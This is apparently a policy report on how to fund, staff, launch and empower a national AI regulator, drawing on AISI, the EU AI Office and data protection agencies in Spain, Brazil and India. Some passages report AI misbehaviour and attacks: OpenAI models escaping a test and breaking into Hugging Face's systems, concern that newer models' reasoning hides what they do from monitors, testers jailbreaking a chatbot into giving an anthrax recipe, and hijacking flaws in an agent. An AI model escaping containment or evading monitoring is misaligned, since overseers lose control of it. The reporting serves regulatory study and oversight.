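The 2025 Spending Review gave AISI £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, and DSIT divided this equally over four years. The Campaign for Science and Engineering's *Analysis of DSIT R&D budget allocations* (2025) welcomed DSIT's first multi-year research budget since 2022 because it gave more security and made planning easier. An institute with a budget set until 2030 can offer researchers three-year contracts.

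But the government can change a settlement. DSIT called its figures a guide and kept the right to move money away from programmes that disappointed it. In July 2026 Andy Burnham's new government disbanded DSIT and moved AISI to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. According to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*, Lionel Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, warned that such a reorganisation takes 12 months, "an eternity in AI". More money for AISI followed within three months, but a less popular institute might have lost its place in the budget.

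#### A levy on a million organisations

An annual levy, the data protection fee, funds the UK Information Commissioner's data protection work, while a government grant pays for the regulator's work on freedom of information. Most organisations that use personal data have to pay the fee, though some, including certain non-profit bodies, are exempt. Since February 2025 the smallest organisations have paid £52, small and medium-sized ones £78, and those with more than 250 staff and a turnover above £36 million £3,763.

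More than a million organisations pay the fee, so none can threaten the regulator by withholding it. The fee is easy to calculate because the regulator only needs to know an organisation's size. An organisation that doesn't pay risks a penalty of up to one and a half times the top fee.

The fee has two weaknesses. Ministers set it, and they left it unchanged from 2018 to 2025 while prices rose. In 2024 the government proposed an increase of 37.2%, but settled on 29.8% after consulting the organisations that would pay. The fee also barely reflects how much work a company creates for the regulator. A social media company with a billion users pays the same £3,763 as a furniture maker with 300 employees. If an investigation takes 3,500 hours, as in the example, at an illustrative £60 an hour, it costs £210,000, or about 56 top-tier fees.

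A levy on advanced AI developers could match the Authority's workload more closely, because the Authority would know how many models each company had submitted. However, there might be only eight payers, and if one left the country, the Authority could lose an eighth of its income or more. It should keep a reserve large enough to cover its biggest payer's levy for a year.

Large companies can afford to challenge a regulator's fees in court. Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission charges very large online platforms for the cost of supervising them. Meta and TikTok challenged their 2023 fees, and in September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that set them because the Commission had set out the calculation method in the wrong kind of legal act. The Court kept the fees in effect for up to 12 months so that the Commission could correct the mistake. Legislators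 can reduce this risk by putting the calculation method in the law itself.

#### Fees, fines and gifts

Since 2012, Britain's Health and Safety Executive has charged companies for the time its inspectors spend on their serious breaches, which gives the regulator a financial reason to find them. Martin Temple, who reviewed the Executive for the government in 2014, concluded that the scheme had damaged the Executive's reputation for impartiality. Another review that year found no evidence that the charge had influenced enforcement decisions. Both findings can be true, because a company may suspect an inspector's motives even if the inspector has behaved properly.

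Retained fines create the same suspicion and provide a less reliable income. The US Crime Victims Fund, which pays for services to victims, relies largely on federal criminal fines. A Senate committee worried about the fund's finances directed the Justice Department to keep reminding its lawyers that fines and other penalties could go there. Managers at a regulator that keeps its fines could easily send their investigators a similar reminder. The UK Information Commissioner has a better arrangement. It can keep up to £7.5 million a year from fines, but only to cover agreed legal costs, and the rest goes to the Treasury. This helps the regulator defend a fine in court without rewarding it for imposing a bigger one.

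Companies can also give a public body access to their products instead of money. The October package includes £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which OpenAI and Anthropic will support with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The lab will study biological threats, so it has a good use for the credits. But an institute that tests the same companies' models should pay for access or obtain it under a legal power, because a company could withdraw free access after a bad test result.

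The AI Authority would do best with a five-year budget settlement for its core staff and a levy on developers for its evaluations. Parliament should set the method for both. Fines should go to the treasury, apart from agreed legal costs.

### Competing with AI companies for staff

The scarcest specialists are those who can draw out a model's capabilities. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four AISI experts who tried to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. It refused their direct requests, so they used their own algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it gave a recipe. A team like this needs people who understand how models work and can write the attack software. It also needs a biologist who can tell a dangerous answer from a plausible but useless one.

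AI companies want to hire the same people as the public body does. The body will also need security engineers to protect the models it tests, and investigators who can explain a computer log to a judge. These engineers and investigators have a wider choice of employers, but fewer of those employers pay millions.

#### Pay

Ordinary civil service salaries are too low to attract technical specialists, so the AI Security Institute (AISI) adds a technical allowance. Its *Expression of Interest* gives the following pay for technical jobs.

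| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 |

These jobs are outside the government's normal pay framework for digital specialists. The base salary at the top two levels is within the £67,250 to £79,440 range that the AI Security Institute (AISI) advertised for a non-technical manager, its *Head of Business Operations*. The allowance therefore lets AISI pay a leading engineer nearly twice as much without raising everyone else's salary.

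The employer pays a pension contribution of 28.97%, but only on the base salary. At level 7 this is about £21,600 a year, roughly half of what it would be on the full £145,000. This saves the state money but makes the offer less attractive to someone who might stay for a whole career.

Even the highest salary, £145,000, is far below what companies pay. The New York Times reports that many AISI staff gave up pay packages worth millions of dollars, and that some described their work as a "tour of duty". AISI attracts them with access to unreleased models, freedom to publish and a chance to influence government. These advantages depend on developers' cooperation and ministers' interest, and an institute that lost either would find it much harder to recruit at that salary.

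Pay at the top can also cause problems, because a body that wants the best engineers has to accept that they may earn more than its director. The advertisement for AISI's director offered between £100,000 and £162,500, so the person in charge of policy, national security and operations could earn less than a senior engineer.

#### Hiring without open competition

British civil servants normally get their jobs through fair and open competition, which takes time. In 2024 AISI told the Civil Service Commission, which enforces this rule, that the people it wanted usually went from application to first day at work in about a week. The Commission's solution, described in its *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), was to give AISI "class approvals", which let it appoint a small number of people to certain types of job without an open competition or a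 separate request for each person.

In return, AISI had to put candidates through several technical and behavioural interviews and report regularly to the Commission. The Commission publishes the exceptions it approves for senior appointments. As AISI's reporting improved, the Commission let it make more of these appointments and has since offered the arrangement to other organisations.

Class approvals mattered most for senior jobs, because departments can already approve exceptions of up to two years at lower grades (Civil Service Commission, 2024). DSIT's *Response* to a request for information confirms that many of its recent exceptions went to technical staff at the institute.

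Other governments could copy this cheaply. The risk is that an institute hires people its staff already know, which is easy in a field as small as AI safety. It could then miss good candidates and end up with a team whose members share assumptions. A government should publish anonymous figures on where all recruits came from, including junior staff.

AISI hires more slowly than the companies. According to its careers page, technical candidates take one or two skills assessments and have two to four interviews, including one with its leaders. Fitting all this into a week would be hard, and some jobs also require security vetting. A public body should keep the skills tests, because a poor evaluator can approve a dangerous model. It can save time by booking every interview when it invites the candidate and by making the offer on the day of the last one.

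#### Nationality and vetting

AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas. Candidates for other jobs must meet the civil service's nationality rules, for example by having Commonwealth citizenship or indefinite leave to remain. This difference makes sense because the shortage is mainly in technical skills.

Vetting is a bigger obstacle. The two lower levels of national security clearance usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and the highest usually requires ten. Not every job needs clearance, but an expert who arrives from California may have to wait two years before working with secret intelligence on biological weapons.

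This fits badly with AISI's short appointments. The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 appointments at the institute between April and October 2025, from research engineers to a chief information security officer, each approved for 24 months. Someone recruited from abroad for that long would qualify for clearance only as the job ended.

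A body can partly work around foreign recruits' lack of security clearance by having them build the testing software and run evaluations with harmless substitutes for secret material, while cleared colleagues do the rest. It should also offer these recruits contracts of three or four years from the start.

#### Turnover

Short appointments increase the number of posts a body needs. Suppose each specialist stays for 24 months and spends the first three learning the job, and the post is empty for three months after they leave. The body then gets 21 months of full work from each post every 27 months. It would need about 45 posts to do the work of 35 specialists.

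Leaders also leave, and AISI's careers page quotes a former chief scientist and a former research director. The institute had an interim director in May 2026 and two new directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, by the end of November. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, became its vice-chair in September, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The advertisement for a director gave an expected stay of at least three years, which neither side could enforce.

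Some turnover is useful, because someone who left an AI developer three years ago may know little about how it builds models now. The body needs a permanent core of perhaps a third of its specialists to maintain its methods and records. New recruits should overlap with the people they replace, which means paying two salaries for a month or two. Governments can also lose staff through their own decisions, as when CISA lost about a third of its workforce in 2025.

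Secondments, in which another employer lends someone for a fixed period, suit work that comes in bursts. The Commission's list includes lawyers from private firms seconded to Britain's Competition and Markets Authority for five to eight months, and academics advising the Foreign Office for two years. Five months is long enough for a lawyer to help with one large case, but too short for an evaluator who needs three months to learn the system. A person on loan from an AI company also should not test that company's models.

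### What to buy and what to keep

Outside experts can do some of the body's work. The AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, and in 2025 the AI Office offered contracts worth about €9 million for help evaluating dangerous capabilities and other risks. In Britain, Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to help set the requirements for firms that test AI in critical infrastructure. The UK Accreditation Service could then certify the firms that meet them, which would give public bodies a list of suppliers.

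Certification would save each buyer from checking a firm's basic competence. It would not show whether the firm had done a particular test well or hoped to win future work from the developer whose model it tested. Contracts should require firms to disclose their work for developers and bar them from testing a current client's models.

Research grants can reach people who would never join a government. AISI has awarded over £27 million to more than 60 teams around the world through its Alignment Project. It also launched a £5 million fund with grants of up to £200,000, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn AISI against overstretching its technical staff and say it should avoid funding research. Their concern is reasonable because choosing good projects requires the same experts who test models. AISI could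 let a research council handle the applications and lend it experts to help make the final choice.

Scientific panels are better at judgement than at routine work. The AI Act's panel has up to 60 independent experts, who can formally alert the AI Office to a dangerous model. Their advice is useful when a test result is ambiguous, but experts with full-time university jobs cannot run 30 evaluations a year.

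Shared laboratories help most with equipment that one country would rarely use. The AI Act provides for EU testing facilities that national authorities can consult. Software is even easier to share. AISI gives away Inspect, its evaluation software, and testers in several countries, including the United States, use it. A small country can start with these tools and spend its money on people who understand the results.

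The body has to keep enough expertise on its staff to judge the work others do for it. The American aviation regulator delegated much of the checking of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees. In 2019, after two crashes had killed 346 people, an international panel of aviation authorities found that the regulator's staff had known too little about the flight-control software involved in the crashes to assess it independently.

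When an AI body hires a contractor to run tests, its own staff should choose the questions each test must answer and decide whether the results show a breach. They should hold the raw data as well as the contractor's report, so they can check the conclusions and defend them in court. They should also repeat some evaluations themselves, without telling the contractor which ones.

Contracting out some evaluations takes fewer staff than doing them all in-house. Suppose the AI Authority has 60 evaluations to complete and pays contractors for half of them. Its staff spend 60 hours preparing and reviewing each contracted evaluation, and repeat three of them in full at 900 hours each. These checks add 4,500 hours of work, but the Authority still needs only about 51 FTE instead of 73. It may save little money because it has to pay the contractors, but it has 22 fewer posts to fill.

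## Starting a new body

The AI Authority has no staff, bank account or inspection rules on the day the law creating it takes effect, and nobody who can sign a job offer. Its launch team has to solve some of these problems in order but can work on others in parallel.

### The order of the steps

A new body must first be established in law, because until then it can't employ anyone. It then needs an interim head, who can start within days and sign contracts during the search for a permanent one. The interim head should be on loan from another public body and agree not to apply for the permanent job, so that they don't depend on the minister's favour. The body should receive its first budget at about the same time, because until then a ministry pays its bills and can choose which ones to pay.

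Hiring the core staff depends on having both a head and funding. The first ten people should include a lawyer, a recruiter, an accountant and an experienced investigator, because they will write the procedures and hire everyone else.

Work on procedures, information systems and guidance can then proceed in parallel. The procedures include delegated rules, which set details that a law leaves to a minister or regulator, such as how to calculate a fine. Work on the case-management software should run a few weeks behind the draft procedures, because software designed without them may have nowhere to record a company's reply. Guidance can also start from the drafts, and companies' questions about it will show where the rules are unclear.

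A new body must have trained staff, final procedures and a secure place to keep evidence before it starts inspections. Before it imposes a sanction, it must finish the inspection, receive the company's reply and have a published method for setting the amount. If it skips one of these steps to look tough, it will probably lose the first appeal against its decisions.

Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA, planned to follow a similar order. Its *Memoria y Plan Inicial de Actuación* (2024) lists seven launch objectives: governing bodies, goals, structure and premises, staff, procedures, information technology, and communication. The list stops before inspections and sanctions, the stages that test whether the earlier work was good enough.

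### A 24-month schedule

The schedule below is for the AI Authority, with its estimated staff of 47. Month 0 is when its law takes effect.

| Months | Step | What it needs first | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Legal establishment | An act of parliament | An outside lawyer can find the clause behind every power |
| 0–1 | Interim head | Legal establishment | The head has signed a contract in the Authority's name |
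| 0–2 | First budget | Legal establishment | The Authority has paid a bill from its own account |
| 1–9 | Core hires and permanent head | Interim head and budget | The permanent head and 20 staff are at work |
| 3–12 | Procedures and delegated rules | First lawyers and investigators | Staff can take an invented case from report to fine without finding a gap |
| 4–12 | Information systems | Budget and draft procedures | A test incident report sent on a Sunday reaches the duty officer within an hour |
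| 6–14 | Guidance | First specialists and draft rules | Five companies read it and give the same answer to a sample question |
| 14–20 | First inspections | Trained staff, final procedures and secure systems | A lawyer acting for an imaginary company can't get the evidence excluded |
| 20–24 | First sanctions | A finished inspection, the company's reply and a method for setting fines | A second team, given the same file, arrives at a similar fine |

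A delay in hiring or in the procedures pushes back everything after it. Late guidance is less serious for the Authority, though companies will suffer from it. The head should publish each test result and, after a failure, tell parliament which later dates will move. If the inspections find no serious breach, the Authority should publish that finding instead of looking for someone to fine by month 24.

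Two years is an ambitious timeline for starting a new body. Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, took 32 months from its first directors to its first fine, largely because it finished its method for calculating fines so late. After passing its data protection act, India took 27 months just to issue the rules under it. Delegated rules seem to be the step most likely to be delayed, so the launch team should start drafting them before the law passes.

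### The deadline that most EU countries missed

Most member states were behind schedule one week before the AI Act's deadline of 2 August 2025 for naming market surveillance and notifying authorities, according to the academic study *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*. In September, Ireland described itself as one of the few countries fully ready, Kroet (2025) reported in *Ireland appoints 15 authorities to check on businesses’ AI Act compliance*.

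Later counts measure slightly different things. In March 2026 the Commission listed single contact points for eight of the 27 member states. In April Cullen International's *Only a few EU countries have designated competent authorities* (2026) surveyed 19 countries and found national AI laws in Denmark, Finland and Italy, and proposals in nine others. The fullest count is a tracker by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. As of 17 June 2026, nine countries had named both kinds of authority, twelve had named one or had plans under way, and six had named none.

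At most six of those nine met the deadline, because Italy's law took effect in October 2025, Slovenia's in November and Finland's in January 2026. Germany's law came into force after the June count and should bring the total to at least ten.

Designating an authority also doesn't prove that it is responding to the public. B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported in August that Denmark had no national supervisor and no route for complaints. A Danish law had named three market surveillance authorities a year earlier, so the newspaper appears to be wrong about the supervisor, but it may still be right that Danes had nowhere to complain.

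Most of the late countries were waiting for legislation. Luxembourg introduced its bill in December 2024 and had not passed it 18 months later. The Dutch government published its draft only in April 2026, with roles for ten authorities. Poland's bill had passed one chamber of parliament. Belgium's governing parties had agreed on the telecoms regulator, but nobody had appointed it. Austria had opened a service desk to help companies with the Act but had not given any authority the power to enforce it.

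By contrast, all 27 countries had named the bodies that protect fundamental rights under the Act. That task mostly required governments to list existing organisations. A market surveillance authority needs new powers and a system of fines, and several ministries may want to control it.

#### More time for the high-risk rules

The EU then used the AI Omnibus to give companies more time to comply with the high-risk rules. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of those rules would have applied. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software. The new date for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, is 2 August 2028, according to Data Protection Report (2026). The delays are 16 and 12 months respectively.

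FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation, says the delay should allow technical standards, guidelines and national authorities to be in place before enforcement begins. The missing standards are a better reason for delay than the unready authorities, because a company that wants to comply needs to know how accurate its hiring program must be, and the standards will help answer that. Governments were themselves responsible for not having their authorities ready, and the delay removed some of the pressure to fix this.

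Other parts of the Act were not delayed. According to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, new bans took effect on 2 December 2026 on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. In a country that still has no market surveillance authority, victims may have to rely on the police or on other laws.

### Three launches

Spain, Brazil and India each created a new body for a new law, but they took the steps in different orders.

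| | AESIA (Spain) | ANPD (Brazil) | Data Protection Board (India) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First legal basis | December 2021 | December 2018 | August 2023 |
| Detailed structure | August 2023 | August 2020 | November 2025 |
| First permanent head | June 2024 | November 2020 | None by mid-November 2026 |
| Staff | Still awarding permanent jobs in July 2026 | 36 posts at first; 200 specialist posts added in 2025 | Chairperson and four members planned |
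| First actions | Compliance guides | Two-year plan for writing rules | None; the ministry opened its portal |
| Main duties on companies | From December 2027 | From September 2020 | From May 2027 |
| First fine | Needed a national law in June 2026 | July 2023 | None |

#### AESIA, an agency ahead of its law

Spain deliberately set up its AI agency, AESIA, early. Its parliament authorised the agency in a budget law in December 2021, eight months after the Commission proposed the AI Act. AESIA's statute, published in BOE's *Real Decreto 729/2023* (2023), came a year before the Act entered into force.

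Staffing AESIA took longer than creating it. Its governing council chose Ignasi Belda as the first director general from 106 applicants (ESMARTCITY, 2024), nine months after the statute took effect. La Moncloa's *AESIA* (2024), a government presentation from the same month, still listed hiring a "critical mass" of staff as a next step. Staff began working on site in A Coruña in February 2025, in a temporary office because the permanent building needed renovation (Casadomo, 2025). The council consists of six ministry representatives, one AI expert and the director, so ministers had strong control over the agency from the start.

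AESIA used its head start mainly to help companies. In December 2025 it published 16 guides to the AI Act, drawing on a Spanish trial with developers of high-risk systems. Its plan also includes an AI safety institute, public education and support for energy-efficient AI. Such work is more pleasant than inspecting companies, so a young agency could easily spend its first years on it.

Spain's delay in passing its own law has held back enforcement of the AI Act. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, reviewed a draft that would define breaches of the Act, cap the fines and settle which bodies may impose them. Spanish law requires at least some of these details before an authority can punish anyone. In June 2026, nearly three years after Spain set up its AI agency, AESIA, the law was still a draft, and the Future of Life Institute's tracker listed the country as only partly ready. The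 following month, AESIA's *Resolución de la Dirección* (2026) dealt with the award of permanent jobs.

#### ANPD, from the presidency to an agency

Brazil's congress included a data protection authority in the data protection law it passed in 2018, but President Michel Temer vetoed that part, arguing that only the president could propose a new federal body. That December he created the authority, the ANPD, by provisional measure and placed it inside the office of the president. It had no directors or internal structure for its first 20 months.

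On 26 August 2020, the Senate refused to postpone the law's main duties again. The same day, the government issued a decree that set out the ANPD's structure and gave it 36 posts. The duties took effect in September, and the first directors arrived in November. Congress had separately delayed the fines until August 2021, which gave the ANPD some months to prepare.

The ANPD began by telling companies, in a two-year plan, which rules it would write and in what order. It adopted rules for inspections in October 2021, but finished its method for calculating fines only in February 2023. The law did not let the ANPD fine anyone without this method, so for 18 months it had a power to fine that it could not use. In July 2023 it fined Telekall Infoservice a total of 14,400 reais, or about $3,000. Telekall was a small company that had offered lists of voters' phone numbers for election campaigns.

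A small first case lets a regulator test its procedure against an opponent with few lawyers, although it does little to deter other companies. A year after its own small first case, Brazil's data protection authority (ANPD) ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' personal data to train AI. The ANPD lifted the order after Meta agreed to changes, including clearer information for users and an easier way to object.

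The independence of Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, also grew in stages. A 2019 law described its place in the presidency as temporary and called for a review within two years of its structure taking effect. In 2022 Congress made it an autonomous body with its own assets. A provisional measure of September 2025, which Congress confirmed in early 2026, turned it into a regulatory agency and created 200 specialist posts, as it prepared to enforce a new law protecting children online. The review date helped bring this about, because it made the next step part of the original plan.

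#### India's Data Protection Board, open without members

India's parliament passed its Digital Personal Data Protection Act on 11 August 2023. The government published the rules in November 2025, after receiving 6,915 comments, according to the Press Information Bureau's *DPDP Rules, 2025 Notified* (2025). It brought the law into force in three stages. The provisions creating the Data Protection Board applied at once. Registration followed after a year for "consent managers", licensed services through which people can give or withdraw permission for many companies to use their data. Most duties and penalties start after 18 months, in May 2027.

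Nobody joined India's Data Protection Board in its first year. In May 2026 the technology ministry invited applications for a chairperson and four members, due within 30 days. Chaudhary (2026), in *India's Data Protection Board*, notes that the selection committees existed by then, so setting them up was no longer causing the delay. On 14 November the ministry had still not finalised any appointment, an official told Hindustan Times (*Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members*, 2026).

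On that day the ministry opened an online portal for consent managers. Applicants need a net worth of at least 20 million rupees, according to *India opens consent manager registration with a ₹2 crore net worth floor* (Rijo, 2026). Companies can apply, but the Board has to decide which ones to register. At the end of the month, Verma (2026) asked in *DPDP Dilemma* whether the Board was ready.

The Madhya Pradesh High Court sent a case to the Board even though the Board had no members who could hear it. The petitioner wanted to stop Instagram from dropping end-to-end encryption, which keeps messages unreadable to everyone except the sender and recipient. The court told the petitioner to take the case to the Board within seven days, and told the Board to hold a hearing and decide within 15 days. Chaudhary suggests that courts should let people return to them directly if the Board can't act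 in time, which would be a sensible rule for any new body.

### Duties first or capacity first

The case for setting duties first is that a date forces people to prepare. Companies rarely pay for a new system to comply with a law that may never apply, and finance ministries rarely fund an inspectorate with nothing to inspect. A regulator also never feels completely ready, so duties that start only when it does may never start. Even before the regulator is working, people may be able to use their new rights in court. Brazilians could sue companies under the data protection law before the ANPD had issued any fines.

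The case for building capacity first is that early enforcement shapes what companies expect. If a deadline passes without enforcement, careful companies have spent money that their competitors saved. Companies also need someone to explain the rules. *Compliance Without Court* (Somani, 2026) gives the example of India's duty to report data breaches, which has no minimum size, so a leak of ten records triggers the same duty as a leak of ten million. A company that doesn't report a tiny leak can't know whether the Data Protection Board will object. The paper advises companies to record how they interpreted each unclear rule and why, since the Board may later judge conduct from before its members were appointed.

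Brazil offers the best evidence that duties can force governments to prepare, because its government produced in a day what it had not produced in 20 months. The AI Act's deadline had a much weaker effect, probably in part because it was an instruction to governments with no immediate penalty for missing it, whereas Brazil's deadline concerned rights people were about to gain. The EU then postponed the duties that would have made the missing authorities most noticeable.

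India's official timetable put the Board 18 months ahead of most duties, although Chaudhary and Somani both criticise the country for building in the wrong order. The timetable's weakness was that it set fixed dates for companies but none for the government to appoint the Board's members. Spain shows a different limit of building capacity first, because its agency has offices and experts but can't punish anyone until parliament finishes its part.

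The evidence covers only three launches and one EU deadline, so other explanations are possible, including ordinary political delay. But the cases support announcing a fixed date for companies' duties and an earlier one for the body's own appointments and rules. Missing the earlier date needs to have a consequence. For example, the AI Authority's law could provide that if no permanent head is in office after nine months, an existing regulator takes over its powers until one takes office. A minister who wanted a new agency would then have a reason to hurry, and people could send complaints to the existing regulator in the meantime.

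Legislators should start the duties on a fixed date rather than wait until the regulator is ready. The Commission's original proposal for the Omnibus tied the high-risk rules to the availability of standards, with a latest possible date, but the European Parliament and member states chose fixed dates. This is better for companies, which can plan for December 2027 but not for an announcement that might come at any time. It would also be better for the AI Authority, provided that it issues warnings and orders but no fines during the first six months of the duties, except for deliberate or dangerous breaches. Companies could then correct honest mistakes, and the Authority could find faults in its own procedures before they lead to a court ruling against it.

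## Supervising developers of advanced AI models

The Commission's powers over developers of general-purpose AI models took effect on 2 August 2026, twelve days after OpenAI admitted that its models had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. The AI Office therefore had a difficult case on its first day. British and American officials had to rely mainly on agreements with the companies in responding to the same incident.

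### From a question to a fine

A case normally starts with a request for information. *Article 91*, in the European Commission's online edition of the AI Act, lets the Commission ask a provider for the documents the Act requires and for anything else it needs to judge whether the provider complies. Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for a false or incomplete answer. A provider's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible for their answers. The AI Office can also hold what the Act calls a structured dialogue with the provider before sending a request.

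If a developer's answers are not enough, the AI Office can test the model. The European Commission's *Article 92* also lets the Office test a model to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a danger of large-scale harm, particularly after an alert from the AI Act's scientific panel. Before any test, the Office must consult the AI Board, which is made up of representatives of the member states.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which the European Commission adopted 13 days before its powers began, makes this power much more concrete. Evaluators can get the same access as the company's own employees, including access to the source code, the servers and the model's weights (the numbers, produced by training, that determine how the model behaves). The Commission can also make the company switch off any logs that would record the evaluators' work. This is valuable because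 a developer that saw the test questions could train its next model to pass them.

Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can then order the company to meet certain duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can order the company to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", so the AI Office must test the model first. A company can avoid an order by offering its own commitments, which the Commission can make binding. A recall would work well for a model on the developer's own servers, because the developer can block European users. It would do little about an open model that people have already downloaded.

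As a last step, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently broke the rules, gave a misleading answer, ignored a required measure or refused access to a model, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, and the European Commission's *Article 101* bases the percentage on worldwide turnover in the previous financial year. A provider with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million.

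The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million, and below that the €15 million applies. A start-up with a turnover of €50 million could in theory be fined 30% of that, but the Act requires fines to be proportionate.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages plus evidence. Three weeks is short for a dispute about how a model behaves, though the company can ask for more time. The company receives the documents mentioned in the findings, with secrets blacked out. Outside lawyers and technical experts it names can normally read the whole unredacted file, as long as they do not pass on its contents. This lets them check evidence from a rival without revealing the rival's secrets to the company.

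The Commission generally has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. Each new request for information restarts this period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time spent in court.

The EU Court of Justice can review every Commission decision under the Act, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* sets out, and can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. An appeal does not automatically suspend a decision, so a company ordered to withdraw a model would need to ask the court separately for permission to keep selling it.

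The implementing regulation lets the Commission temporarily keep a model off the market before any of this if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence initially appears to show a breach. This power is similar to the suspension power in the model clause, but without the 30-day limit.

The Commission's power to order interim measures against AI developers may be vulnerable in court. The Digital Services Act explicitly gives the Commission interim powers over online platforms, but Article 93 of the AI Act does not mention interim measures. An AI developer could therefore argue that the Commission used the wrong kind of legal act, as Meta and TikTok successfully did when they challenged their supervisory fees.

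### The first four months

Reports of the first information requests disagree on dates and numbers, mostly because they describe different requests. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, dates the first to 24 August. Henna Virkkunen described two groups of requests in an interview published two days later in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. One group covered safety and security and went to some developers of the most advanced models. The other covered copyright and went to more than 30 companies, especially those that had not published a summary of their training data.

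*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) says that "more than 30" providers received any requests. Euractiv's narrower version is more reliable because it draws on an interview with Virkkunen. The Commission has not published the number of companies that received safety questions.

Those questions covered how developers protect their models from theft, by people or by AI, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The Commission also asked how much access outside evaluators get and what developers do with the evaluators' recommendations. According to Euractiv, if a company ignores such a request, the Commission can send another, and the company then risks a fine for not replying.

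Virkkunen said that some developers received no request in August because the Commission was already in close contact with them. In September the Commission would not say whether OpenAI and Anthropic had received one. By 9 October it had sent both companies formal questions about their incidents, according to *KI-Angriffe* (2026), a report by the news agency dpa-AFX. The Commission therefore first used the powers in August, and the first confirmed use against these two companies was in October.

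The European Commission wanted to know how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that the newest models are harder to monitor. Developers often read a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, and they would lose an important check if that reasoning stopped revealing what the model was doing. The Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel on the same subject on 9 October.

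Commission officials' public statements have gone further than their actions. On 11 September a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or in January. But a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). As of 6 December the Commission had opened no formal proceedings against either company and had not announced a fine for any model provider.

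Four months is too short to call this a failure, since a rushed case could collapse in court. The requests already gave the AI Office a legal right to complete answers, which it lacked in July. Verification is the weaker point. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups and several researchers note that the heaviest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. The Commission has not announced an evaluation under Article 92.

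Some testing in the EU still depends on developers' consent. Agence Europe reported in June that Anthropic had offered ENISA access to its Mythos model. By 10 September ENISA was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Cornelißen. Voluntary access is quicker than a formal evaluation, and the AI Office can still demand access if a developer's offer is too narrow.

### What British testers get by agreement

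Britain's AISI has no such fallback and receives only what developers choose to give it. In September 2025, OpenAI described an unusually generous case, in which AISI tested its protections against biological misuse. OpenAI shared internal details of those protections, versions of the models with some of them switched off, and the reasoning of the system that monitors conversations. AISI submitted more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, some of which led OpenAI to change its software or retrain its filters. Anthropic said the same month that an attack found by government testers had led it to redesign a safeguard instead of patching it.

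This kind of access is deep enough for serious work, but AISI cannot require developers to grant it for the next model or to allow enough time before a launch. There is no public sign that developers routinely hand over weights or training data, and AISI has no right to documents about how a company decided to release a model.

AISI relies on persuading a company's engineers to fix flaws. Persuasion works well for a flaw in a filter, because the repair protects the company's own product. It is much harder when AISI thinks a company should delay a profitable launch, since AISI can then only advise the company and warn ministers. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." The Cabinet Office published this statement as part of a plan for stronger defences, but no British minister could have ordered a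 developer to comply.

AISI publishes some of its results. In its 2024 statement on evaluations, it said it would withhold proprietary and security-sensitive material and keep its methods confidential so that nobody could prepare a model for the tests. It also said it would not certify any model as safe. These limits are reasonable, but if AISI says nothing about a new model, outsiders can't tell whether it found no problem, found one too sensitive to publish or never received the model.

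### American access and the White House Accord

The American testing centre, now called CAISI, has had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since August 2024 that cover major new models before and after release. Under these agreements, its staff found two weaknesses in 2025 in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a method of hijacking the agent could take control about half the time. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses within one business day.

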